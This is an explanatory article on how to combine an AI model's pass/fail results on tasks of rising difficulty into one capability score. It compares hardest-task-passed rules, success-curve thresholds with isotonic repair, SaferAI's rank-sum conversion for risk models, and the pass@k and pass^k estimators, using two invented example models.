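# How to combine an AI model's results on tasks of rising difficulty into one capability score

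## Ranked tasks, repeated attempts and the need for one number

A capability evaluation tests an AI model on a set of tasks, such as programming jobs, hacking exercises or mathematics problems. In the simplest case, each attempt is a pass or a fail, and the evaluator has a ranking of the tasks from easiest to hardest. The evaluator then has to combine the results into one number. This is difficult because AI models often fail tasks ranked as easy and pass tasks ranked as hard, and the common scoring rules then give different scores.

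Language models produce text partly by random sampling, so the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore run each task several times, as the AI security company Irregular advises in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. Each independent run is called an attempt. The raw result is a grid with a row for each task and a column for each attempt, where 1 marks a success and 0 a failure. The third attempt at one task is unrelated to the third attempt at another, so each row can be reduced to its number of successes.

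The tasks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on from easiest to hardest. The model attempts each task *n* times and succeeds *c*ᵢ times on task *i*. The success rate *c*ᵢ/*n* estimates the chance that the model will succeed at that task next time. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) similarly defines a system's performance on a task as the expected value of a collection of 0s and 1s. Plotting the success rates against difficulty gives the success curve.

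### Why evaluators want one number

The demand for one number comes largely from people who have to make decisions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in the SaferAI paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how the leading AI companies manage danger. The companies set capability thresholds, attach safeguards to each one, and test their models to find out which thresholds the models have reached. A threshold is a point on a scale, so someone has to convert a grid of passes and fails into a position on that scale before comparing the two. Irregular concedes that this conversion loses information but defends it on practical grounds, since a risk decision usually needs "one clear number".

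Experts' limited time is a second reason to use one number, as SaferAI's own work shows. Murray and colleagues want to know how much harm criminals could do with a given model. For each quantity in their risk model, they pick about five tasks of rising difficulty. They ask specialists to suppose that each task in turn is the hardest the model can solve, and then to estimate, for example, how likely it is that a crime group could write a certain kind of malware. Even with five questions per quantity, one risk model takes up to a month of part-time work. Asking about every combination of passes and fails on five tasks would require 32 questions per quantity.

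A single number also helps to track progress over time. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a Berkeley group that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, so that it can compare models over periods long enough for any one benchmark to become too easy.

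Some decisions now depend on how fast such a measure rises. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much to the research, where AI is plausibly the cause. An evaluator can't apply a test like that with only a ranking of models, because a step up the scale has to represent roughly the same improvement at the bottom as at the top. The step from passing task 5 to passing task 6 may not be the same size as the step from task 1 to task 2.

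Comparing models is the most familiar use of a single score, and it is where the lost information is easiest to see. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164, so the overall score would mislead somebody choosing a model to write code. An employer also can't learn what a model can do from its high place on the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two that top the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

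A single figure also hides the difference between two kinds of partial success. If a model succeeds in half of all attempts at tasks of a certain length, it might pass half of those tasks every time and never pass the others, or it might have a 50% chance of passing each one. METR addresses this distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The difference is important to anyone who plans to rely on the model, because retrying a failed task can help only in the second case.

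People often quote the figure without its margin of error. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's time horizon estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, so few remained that could show the upper limit of its ability. People can also misread the unit, and METR (2026) has had to explain that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work on its own.

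The simplest single score is the percentage of attempts that succeed, which does not require ranking the tasks by difficulty. Burden argues that ignoring difficulty is a weakness. A system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50% on the same test, but if the tasks are trivial, neither is much good. Using harder tasks would also lower the percentage even though the system had not changed. Burden would prefer a statement about the system itself, such as the largest maze it can reliably solve, but this requires first deciding which mazes are harder.

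### Where a difficulty order comes from

Human completion time is the most concrete basis for ranking tasks by difficulty. Cybench, a benchmark of puzzles from hacking competitions, includes the time that the fastest human team needed for each puzzle, from a few minutes to more than a day. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) ranks the puzzles by this time. It also cites a test of five AI models by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the ranking held up fairly well but not perfectly. Of the 14 puzzles that humans had solved within 32 minutes, every model solved at least 11 on every attempt, while the models solved only a few of the puzzles that had taken humans longer. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) warn that a model that solves a 40-minute puzzle should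 not be expected to solve all the shorter ones.

In some fields, the time a task takes humans hardly predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) left a benchmark out of its main analysis if doubling the human time multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models.

Designers can also assign difficulty levels when they write the tasks. This takes little work and orders the tasks before any model or human has tried them. But a level often only compares a task with others in the same group. *SO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of 2,919 judgement tasks, sorts the tasks in nine of its 11 domains into difficulty tiers, which are set relative to each domain. A top-tier task in one domain may well be easier than a middle-tier task in another, so the tiers do not give a single ranking of the whole benchmark.

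When tasks have neither times nor difficulty levels, someone has to judge how hard they are. BountyBench, a set of security flaws in real software, has no built-in measure of difficulty, so SaferAI ranked its 47 tasks with the help of AI. Murray and colleagues describe the general procedure. A language model first scores each task by itself. It then sees the whole list and produces a second ranking by repeatedly removing the easiest task, and a third by repeatedly removing the hardest. A Borda count merges the three rankings by giving each task points for its position in each one and sorting the tasks by their totals. Human experts then rank the tasks independently, and SaferAI found high agreement between their ranking and the language model's. This suggests that the language model's ranking reflects what experts think looks hard, but it doesn't show which tasks an AI model will fail when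 it attempts them.

The remaining way to order tasks is directly from AI models' own results, counting the tasks that most models fail as hard. Murray and colleagues define difficulty this way, as the success rate across a representative sample of models, although the rankings they use come from human times and machine judgement. Epoch AI applies the idea to whole benchmarks, with difficulty inferred statistically from overlapping results and "not set by hand". The method needs results from many models and is less reliable at the top of the range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together, acknowledges that it probably overstates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks. Most scores on those benchmarks lie on the flat part of the curve, where they give little information about how much harder one benchmark is than another.

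A difficulty order from any of these sources is an average over a group, either human competitors or earlier AI models, and the model under test may not resemble that average. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models do better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their overall index would suggest. The mismatch can be just as large within one field. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in unfamiliar code, the task scores of two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlate only moderately (0.42). Their scores differ by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and Astra on six, so no single ranking of those tasks could be right for both models.

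### The cumulative pattern

Suppose for a moment that the order is perfect and that luck plays no part, so that one attempt per task is enough. A model then passes everything up to some point and nothing beyond it. This is the cumulative pattern: whenever the model passes a task, it also passes every easier one. Psychologists know it as a Guttman pattern, after Louis Guttman, who studied such scales in the 1940s. With *x*ᵢ = 1 for a pass on task *i* and 0 for a fail, the condition for eight tasks is

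*x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ ≥ … ≥ *x*₈.

Eight passes and fails can combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways. If a model that passes a task always passes every easier one too, only nine of these are possible, one for each number of passes from zero to eight. The number of passes therefore determines the whole record. A model with five passes must have passed tasks 1 to 5 and failed 6, 7 and 8. The count also always matches the number of the hardest task passed, so there would be little reason to argue over which to report. Without that condition, five passes could come from 56 different records, and the hardest task passed could be any from 5 to 8.

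Murray and colleagues require benchmarks whose tasks can be ordered so that success on a hard task implies success on all easier ones. This means the experts don't have to consider how tasks interact. Real results can differ greatly from this pattern. In the BountyBench ranking, the best system that Murray, Quarks and colleagues knew of in late 2025 had solved five of the 47 tasks, with up to three attempts at each. It solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, so its hardest success was number 41 even though it solved only five tasks.

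An order violation is a pair of tasks where the model fails the easier one and passes the harder one. Some violations come from a bad ranking or an odd gap in the model's skills, but chance can produce them even when the ranking is right. For example, if a model succeeds 80% of the time on one task and 40% of the time on the next harder one, and tries each once, it will fail the easier and pass the harder in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of cases. Repeated attempts help to separate these chance violations from real gaps.

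### Two models with the same total

Two imaginary models, A and B, each make five attempts at each of eight tasks, which have difficulty levels 1 to 8. The table gives the number of successes, *c*ᵢ, out of *n* = 5.

| Task (level) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Model B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 21 |

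Models A and B each succeed in 21 of 40 attempts, or 52.5%, and their results are identical on five of the eight tasks. B has four fewer successes than A on task 2, but three more on task 6 and one more on task 8.

With several attempts per task, the evaluator must also choose a pass mark, and practice varies widely. Murray and colleagues told their experts to imagine a model that solves the task more than 90% of the time, while Irregular gives a success rate of 10% as an example of a cut-off. Model A never succeeds more often on a harder task than on an easier one, so its passes form a cumulative pattern at any mark from one success in five to all five, whereas Model B's passes break the pattern at every mark.

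Bad luck is a poor explanation for B's result on task 2. If B's true chance of success there were 80%, it would succeed at most once in five attempts less than 1% of the time. The gap between B's three successes on task 6 and its two on task 5 could easily be chance. Its single success on task 8 is harder to interpret, because it may be a fluke or the first sign of an ability that A lacks.

Whether the two models count as equally capable depends on what the score is for. An evaluator who fears what a model might do at its best will look at task 8, while a company that wants dependable work will look at task 2. Three families of scoring rule treat such results differently. A hardest-passed rule scores a model by the most difficult task or level it passes. An any-success rule counts a task as passed if at least one attempt at it succeeds. A statistical model places the AI model's ability and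 the tasks' difficulty on one scale, and the score is the ability that best fits the whole record of successes and failures.

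## Scoring by the hardest task passed

A hardest-passed score is easy to understand, because someone who knows the tasks learns more from hearing that a model reaches level 6 than from hearing that its success rate is 52.5%. The rule also needs only an order of difficulty, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate how much harder task 6 is than task 5. But the evaluator has to decide how many successes count as a pass and whether failures on easier tasks matter. The invented Model B scores 1, 6 or 8 depending on those decisions.

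### Three versions of the rule

The most generous version counts a task as passed if the model succeeds at it at least once. The score is the number of the hardest task passed. Model A succeeds twice on task 5 and never on tasks 6, 7 or 8, so it scores 5. Model B succeeds once on task 8, so it scores 8, and it would still score 8 if it had failed all 39 of its other attempts.

The majority version requires success in most attempts, here at least three of five. Model A's two successes on task 5 are no longer enough, so it scores 4. Model B's single success on task 8 doesn't count either, but its three successes on task 6 do, so it scores 6. That score also depends on a single attempt, since B would drop to 4 with only two successes on task 6.

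Model B's four failures on task 2 don't lower its score under either of the previous versions, but they do under the no-failure-below version. In this version, the evaluator starts at the easiest task, works up, and stops at the first task the model fails in most attempts. The score is the number of the task just before that one. Model A passes tasks 1 to 4 and again scores 4. Model B fails task 2 and scores 1, however well it does on tasks 3 to 8.

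When results form a cumulative pattern, the majority and no-failure-below versions always give the same score, as they do for Model A. For Model B, the two scores are five levels apart. An evaluator can compute both from the same results and treat a large gap as a sign that the difficulty order does not hold for that model.

A majority pass mark also discards information, because it counts three successes in five the same as five, and two the same as none. This can distort any later analysis. *CurveShift* (2026) simulates an analyst who converts each task's success rate to a pass or a fail at 50% and then fits a statistical curve. The true value for how sharply the tasks separated strong models from weak ones was 1.0. The analysis of passes and fails estimated it at 0.49, while an analysis of the full success counts estimated it at 0.83. The distortion was worst on hard tasks, where almost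 every result becomes a fail whatever the model's ability.

### How extra attempts and extra tasks raise the score

The at-least-once score is a maximum, and a maximum tends to rise as the evaluator collects more results, even if the model stays the same. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's chance of success in one attempt at task *i*, and let it make *n* independent attempts at each of eight tasks. It scores at least *j* unless it fails every attempt at task *j* and at everything harder. Therefore

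P(score ≥ *j*) = 1 − [(1 − *p*ⱼ) × … × (1 − *p*₈)]ⁿ.

The chance of total failure is a product of terms between 0 and 1. Another attempt or another hard task adds more terms to the product, which can only lower that chance or leave it unchanged.

Extra attempts can raise an at-least-once score considerably. Suppose Model A's true chances on tasks 1 to 5 equal its observed success rates, and that it has a 5% chance at each of tasks 6, 7 and 8. A's results don't rule this out, because a model with these chances would fail all 15 attempts at the three hardest tasks 46% of the time. Its average score would be 4.7 with one attempt per task, 6.1 with five and 7.5 with 20. Adding hard tasks also raises the chance of a lucky success. Five attempts at one task with a 5% chance produce a success 23% of the time, but five attempts at each of ten such tasks produce at least one success 92% of the time.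 Two at-least-once scores are therefore comparable only if both models tried the same tasks the same number of times.

Requiring success in a majority of attempts solves half of this problem. A model with a 5% chance at a task will succeed in three or more of five attempts only about 0.1% of the time, and further attempts make a lucky majority even rarer. But adding tasks still raises the score. A model with a 40% chance at a task succeeds in a majority of five attempts 32% of the time, so with ten such tasks it has a 98% chance of passing at least one. The no-failure-below version has the opposite bias, because every additional easy task is another chance to fail. A model with an 80% chance at each of ten easy tasks will fail a majority of attempts on at least one of them about 45% of the time.

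Real results show something like this drift. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) reported the longest "first solve time" (the fastest human team's time) among the hacking puzzles each AI model solved, which is a hardest-passed score in minutes. In one set of tests, which split each puzzle into guided steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 11 minutes with one attempt per puzzle and 52 minutes with the best of three attempts. The score rose almost fivefold, although the share of puzzles solved rose only from 15% to 17.5%, which is one more puzzle out of 40.

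The same results show how coarse the score can be. Without guidance, the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 got only two different scores. Four tied at a first solve time of 11 minutes, although their success rates ranged from 10% to 17.5%, and the other four tied at 9 minutes. No model solved any of the harder puzzles, the hardest of which had taken humans 24 hours and 54 minutes.

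Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. A model that always passes the hardest available task gets the top score under every version of the rule, so the score gives only a lower limit on its ability. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about the strongest models. It also found that its earlier grading had marked some correct answers as wrong. Grading errors can greatly change hardest-passed scores. If the grader wrongly rejects correct answers to task 1, the no-failure-below score falls to zero, and one wrongly accepted answer to task 8 raises the at-least-once score to the maximum.

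### Starting and stopping rules in human tests

Psychologists faced the same choices more than a century ago. In *A Method of Measuring the Development of the Intelligence of Young Children*, Binet and Simon (1915) grouped short tests by the age at which a normal child passes them. A child should be able to repeat two digits at age three, five digits at age eight, and seven digits at age 15. They counted a digit test as passed if the child succeeded at least once in three tries. According to a later description in Time magazine, the highest group a child could pass determined the child's mental age.

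Children's results did not always follow the order, and later versions of the test allowed for this. One early revision, *The Binet-Simon Scale for Measuring Intelligence*, gave each year's group of tests a total value of one, divided equally among them, so a pass in a group of five was worth 0.2. Dallas Baptist University's *The Stanford-Binet Intelligence Scale* says examiners used a basal age, at which the child passes every test, and a ceiling age, at which the child fails every test. For the invented models, the comparable limits would be the highest level in the unbroken run of passes and the lowest level in the unbroken run of failures. With a majority pass mark, Model A's limits are levels 4 and 5, with nothing between them. Model B's are levels 1 and 7, which leaves most of the scale, levels 2 to 6, uncertain.

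Many tests that psychologists give one-on-one still use such rules to save time. According to *Basal and Ceiling Rules* (Page, 2018), the examiner usually starts at a fairly easy item chosen for the person's age and asks for a set number of correct answers in a row, such as three. If the person doesn't manage this, the examiner generally works backwards through easier items until they do. A stopping rule determines when the examiner ends the section. In the current Wechsler test for children, the Block Design section ends after two consecutive errors and the Similarities section after three.

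Chen, Brinchmann and Braeken (2025), in *Setting Discontinue Rules for Progressive Tests*, explain why these tests don't stop at the first error. One error would be enough if people always passed every item up to some difficulty and failed every harder one. But people sometimes miss items they can do, or guess correctly on items that are too hard for them. The no-failure-below version stops at the first error, so one slip can end the test too early. Test designers avoid this by waiting for two or three errors in a row. If the evaluator instead stops after two consecutive majority failures, Model A's test ends at task 6. Model B's test runs to the end, because its first two consecutive failures are on tasks 7 and 8. Each model passes four tasks before its test ends.

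A starting rule can hide a failure altogether. Suppose an examiner starts Model B at task 4 and works backwards until B passes two tasks in a row. B passes tasks 4 and 3, so the examiner gives it credit for tasks 1 and 2 without testing them. B's total becomes five passes, one more than A's, because it includes credit for the task that B fails four times out of five.

An evaluator can measure how much a stopping rule matters. Chen and colleagues took the results of 209 six-year-olds on a picture vocabulary test with 144 items in blocks of 12. The standard rule ends the test after a block with eight or more errors, and they rescored the children as if four had been enough. The median test length fell from 108 items to 72, but the median child lost 15 points and one child lost 39. A stricter stopping rule can lower a score but never raise it, because the child gets no chance to earn the later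 points. Chen and colleagues doubt that any single rule suits every test.

An AI evaluator usually has less need to stop a test early. Chen and colleagues say a stopping rule mainly saves time and cost, and also makes the child less tired and frustrated. An AI model doesn't get tired or frustrated and doesn't need an examiner to sit with it, although long tasks can still be expensive. An evaluator who has run every task can also check, as Chen and colleagues did, how much the score changes under different stopping rules.

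### Where the success curve crosses a threshold

Irregular's method uses success rates instead of giving each task a pass or a fail. The evaluator sorts the tasks into difficulty levels, with several tasks at each, and calculates the percentage of attempts that succeed at each level. These percentages form a success curve, and the evaluator reports the level at which it crosses a success rate chosen in advance. Irregular uses 10% as an example, and takes the crossing at that rate as a sign of the difficulty at which a model has some reasonable ability to solve the tasks. Having several tasks per level reduces the influence of any one oddly hard or easy task.

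The method works well when a model's success rate never rises as tasks get harder. Irregular says this is typical, with success rates of nearly 100% at the easy levels, a decline in the middle and almost zero at the top. Model A fits this pattern. It scores 80% on level 4, 40% on level 5 and zero on level 6, so its curve crosses 50% once, between levels 4 and 5, and 10% once, between levels 5 and 6.

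Model B's curve crosses the 50% line five times. It drops below the line at level 2, rises above it at level 3, drops at level 5, rises at level 6 and drops again at level 7. It crosses the 10% line twice, falling to zero at level 7 and rising to 20% at level 8, so it finishes above that line. Irregular's description does not cover a curve that crosses the line more than once. At 50%, an evaluator who uses the first drop will report level 1, and one who uses the last drop will report level 6. These are B's scores under the no-failure-below and majority versions, so an evaluator using the threshold method still has to choose between them.

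One repair is isotonic regression, which replaces the raw curve with the curve that fits it with the smallest total squared error without ever rising. If every level has the same number of attempts, the evaluator averages the success rates of any two neighbouring levels where the harder one has the higher rate, and keeps merging neighbours until no rise remains. If the numbers of attempts differ, levels with more attempts get more weight.

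Model A's curve needs no adjustment. For Model B, levels 2 and 3 have success rates of 20% and 100%, which average 60%. Level 4's rate of 80% is higher than that average, so it joins them, giving the three levels a combined rate of 67% (10 successes in 15 attempts). Levels 5 and 6 average 50%, and levels 7 and 8 average 10%.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
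| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | .8 | .4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, raw | 1 | .2 | 1 | .8 | .4 | .6 | 0 | .2 |
| Model B, repaired | 1 | .67 | .67 | .67 | .5 | .5 | .1 | .1 |

The score is now the highest level at which the curve is at or above the chosen rate.

| Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 8 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 |
| 80% | 4 | 1 |

Model B is three levels ahead at a threshold of 10% and three levels behind at 80%. Both rankings are valid, since a low threshold suits an evaluator worried about what a model can do at its best, and a high one suits a company that wants dependable work. But because the ranking depends on the threshold, the evaluator should choose the threshold before seeing the results.

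Several of these scores would change if a single attempt had gone differently. If Model B had missed its one success at level 8, its repaired rate there would be zero and its 10% score would fall from 8 to 6. One fewer success at level 5 or 6 would lower its 50% score from 6 to 4. One more failure at level 4 would lower Model A's 80% score from 4 to 3. Low thresholds also need many more than five attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a task will fail all of its first five attempts 59% of the time, and all of its first 20 attempts 12% of the time.

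Isotonic regression assumes the difficulty order is correct and treats every rise in the curve as noise. That is reasonable for levels 5 and 6, but bad luck is unlikely to explain B's result at level 2. The repaired curve puts B's chance of passing that level at 67%, which hides what is probably a real weakness.

### SaferAI's conversion to a hardest task

SaferAI uses a hardest-passed score as the input to its estimates of harm from cybercrime. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks with rankable tasks so they could use the hardest task an AI model solves as a stand-in for its overall capability. Even with that simplification, they ask each expert for 50 best guesses, five for each of ten quantities, to model ransomware attacks on small companies.

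In SaferAI's pilot study, experts' estimates depended on what they took "can solve" to mean. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* used five Cybench puzzles, with first solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, cybersecurity experts assumed it was the hardest that an AI model could solve and estimated a crime group's chance of creating working malware with the model's help, starting from 25% without it. The experts asked whether the model solved the puzzle once or consistently, and whether it needed several tries, and they made different assumptions when they answered. The study excluded the answers of two experts who had misinterpreted the question.

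The later methodology is more precise. Murray and colleagues set the pass mark at more than 90% and tell experts that the model solves the easier tasks too and usually fails on harder ones. They also encourage experts to think about what else such a model could do, rather than focus on the skills in that one task.

The assumption that a model also solves the easier tasks is hard to keep in mind. One expert in the pilot put the criminals' chance at 45% when the hardest puzzle the model solved had taken humans 42 minutes, but at 40% when it had taken them 123 minutes. The expert thought the longer puzzle was more tedious and required less creativity. That is a reasonable comparison of the puzzles, but a model that solves the longer one is assumed to solve the shorter one too, so the estimate should not have fallen. Murray and colleagues found similar reversals when they used language models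 as simulated experts.

Real models do not come with a single hardest task that fits this description, so SaferAI has to convert their results into one. Its method for BountyBench, the set of 47 ranked security flaws, uses the sum of the ranks. An analyst adds up the ranks of all the tasks that the model solved. The analyst then finds the largest *m* for which

1 + 2 + … + *m* = *m*(*m* + 1)/2

does not exceed that total, and treats task *m* as the hardest one the model can do. For the system that had solved tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, the ranks add up to 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105 and the first 15 to 120, so the system's converted score is 14. The plain hardest-passed rule gives 41, a simple count gives 5, and the no-failure-below version gives 0, because the system failed task 1.

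If a model solves tasks 1 to *m* and nothing else, the formula returns *m*. Otherwise, the score lies between the number of tasks solved and the rank of the hardest one. A model with five successes scores at least 5, because five different ranks add up to at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5. A model whose hardest success is task 41 scores at most 41, because its ranks can't add up to more than the sum of the first 41. One lucky success has a limited effect. For example, a model that solved only task 47 would score 9. Under the majority pass mark, Models A and B have rank sums of 10 and 14, and both convert to 4.

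The weights are harder to justify. The formula makes task 40 worth eight times as much as task 5, although a ranking doesn't show how much harder one task is than another. The score also depends on how many easy tasks the benchmark includes. Suppose the designers of BountyBench added ten trivial tasks at the bottom and the system solved them all. Its solved tasks would have ranks 1 to 10, 13, 15, 39, 45 and 51, with a sum of 218. This converts to task 20 on the new list, which was task 10 on the old one. The system's score was equivalent to old task 14 before the change, so it would have fallen even though the system solved ten more tasks.

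The converted score also describes a model quite unlike the one SaferAI started with. Experts judged the risk from a model that solves every task up to the one named. The real model had solved only tasks 3 and 5 of the first 14. It had also solved three tasks far beyond number 14, which the experts would have assumed were mostly out of its reach. Murray and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches and call the procedure imperfect.

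The human experts had judged only five BountyBench tasks, so an analyst then has to round down from task 14 to the hardest of those five below it. Murray and colleagues choose a flaw in the program LibreChat and give its rank as 13. But in their list of selected tasks, the LibreChat flaw that the experts judged has a rank of 16. If 16 is correct, the flaw ranks above task 14, and the correct choice would have been task 3. The risk model then assigns a probability of 100% to the chosen task's level and zero to all the others.

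For Cybench, Murray and colleagues had only summary results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they tried three other conversions. The simplest uses the model's overall score, which was 55% of the 37 puzzles Anthropic ran, or about 20. They assumed that the model would fail the five puzzles Anthropic had not run, and that the 20 it solved were the 20 easiest. The other two use Anthropic's results by difficulty group. The model succeeded 99% of the time on easy puzzles (first solve times under 21 minutes), 50% on medium ones (21 to 90 minutes) and 14% on hard ones. One conversion credits the model with only the easy puzzles, and the other adds the easier half of the medium ones.

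| Basis of the conversion | Hardest puzzle assumed solved | Hardest one judged by human experts | Hardest one judged by simulated experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 45 minutes | 11 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Easy group only | under 21 minutes | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Easy group and half of medium | 45 minutes | 11 minutes | 43 minutes |

Murray and colleagues describe the outcomes as almost perfectly consistent, but some of that agreement comes from rounding. The human experts had judged only the puzzles ranked 3, 11, 24, 34 and 38, so any result from 11 to 23 rounds down to the same 11-minute puzzle. The simulated experts had judged ten puzzles, and the conversions based on their judgments differ, giving 11 minutes in one case and 43 minutes in the other two.

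All three conversions also leave out the 14% success rate on hard puzzles. With the same results, Irregular's method would place the model in the hard group at a threshold of 10%, the medium group at 50%, and the easy group at 90%. SaferAI wants to know what a model does consistently, which is defensible when experts have to imagine a dependable tool. That choice is less cautious when criminals can try again, because a 14% success rate matters over repeated attacks.

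Murray and colleagues point to errors in both directions. The BountyBench results allowed three attempts per task, which slightly overstates what the system does consistently. The public leaderboard lacked newer models, so the estimate of the best available AI is probably too low. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage and say they may run the tests themselves in future. They also modelled a "saturated" case, in which an AI model reliably solves every task in both benchmarks. On Cybench, Claude Mythos Preview had almost reached that case by April 2026, four months after they published.

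## Counting any success across attempts

In SaferAI's BountyBench data, a task counts as solved if any of up to three attempts succeeded. Evaluators who use such a rule usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks.

The measure became standard in tests of code-writing models, where a computer can check each attempt by running the program. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex on 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them when given one attempt at each, and 70.2% at least once when given 100.

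### Estimating pass@k

Let *p* be the model's chance of success in one attempt at a task. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Codex solved one of Chen and colleagues' example problems in only 0.5% of attempts. At that rate, it has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

The evaluator doesn't know *p* and has to estimate pass@k from results. Making exactly *k* attempts at each task and counting the tasks with a success gives a score that can change a lot from one evaluation to the next, because each task yields only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, *n*, and calculate how often a random selection of *k* of them would contain a success. They used 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for values of *k* up to 100.

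Suppose that *c* of the *n* attempts succeeded. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. A group of *k* contains no success only if all its members come from the *n* − *c* failures, and there are C(*n* − *c*, *k*) such groups. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

If there are fewer than *k* failures, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

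This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many evaluations. The *k* attempts in each group are independent, so the group contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The groups overlap, but the average of quantities with the same expected value still has that expected value.

Suppose a task has one success in five attempts, and *k* is 3. There are ten ways to choose three of the five attempts. Four of them leave out the success, so the estimate is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the first formula instead gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. For *k* above 1 it is too low on average, because (1 − *p*)ᵏ is a curve, so the effects of overestimating and underestimating *p* don't cancel.

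*Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code-writing agents, warns against treating the test cases for one program as separate attempts in this formula. A program that passes nine of its ten tests is one failed attempt. If each test were counted as an attempt, so that *n* = 10 and *c* = 9, the formula would give the program a perfect score at *k* = 3.

### Any success and every success

A company that lets an AI model handle refunds cares less about whether it can succeed once than about whether it will succeed every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for this purpose. It is the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, again averaged over tasks. The estimate counts the groups of *k* that contain only successes:

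C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

When *k* is 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the average success rate. As *k* grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises. The table gives both for the invented models A and B, each of which attempted eight tasks five times.

| *k* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k, Model A | 52.5% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| pass@k, Model B | 52.5% | 67.5% | 76.3% | 82.5% | 87.5% |
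| pass^k, Model A | 52.5% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| pass^k, Model B | 52.5% | 37.5% | 31.3% | 27.5% | 25.0% |

If a task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, model A solves five of the eight tasks and model B solves seven. If all five attempts must succeed, A solves three and B solves two, so the ranking reverses. The models have the same average because each has 21 successes, but B's are spread over seven tasks and A's over five.

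The gap between the average and pass^k also shows how evenly a real model's successes are spread across tasks. When Yao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as a customer service agent for a simulated shop, it succeeded in about 61% of attempts, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

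The simple formula (*c*/*n*)ᵏ for pass^k is also biased, giving estimates that are too high on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each, includes this formula. For four successes in five attempts and *k* = 3, the formula gives 0.51, while the unbiased estimate is 0.4. The difference shrinks as *n* grows.

### Order violations disappear from view

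Neither pass@k nor pass^k uses the difficulty order, so a bad ranking of the tasks doesn't affect either score. This is an advantage over the hardest-passed rule, because every way of ranking tasks has faults.

But the any-success rule hides order violations. Model B's one success in five on task 2 counts as much as Model A's five in five, so the score doesn't reflect the weakness that most distinguishes B from A. B's results contain four order violations under a majority pass mark, but only one when any success counts as a pass, which is that B fails task 7 and passes task 8. If B has even a small chance of succeeding at task 7, enough further attempts will remove that violation too. The score of seven out of eight also doesn't show which task B failed, and failing the hardest task would mean something different from failing the easiest.

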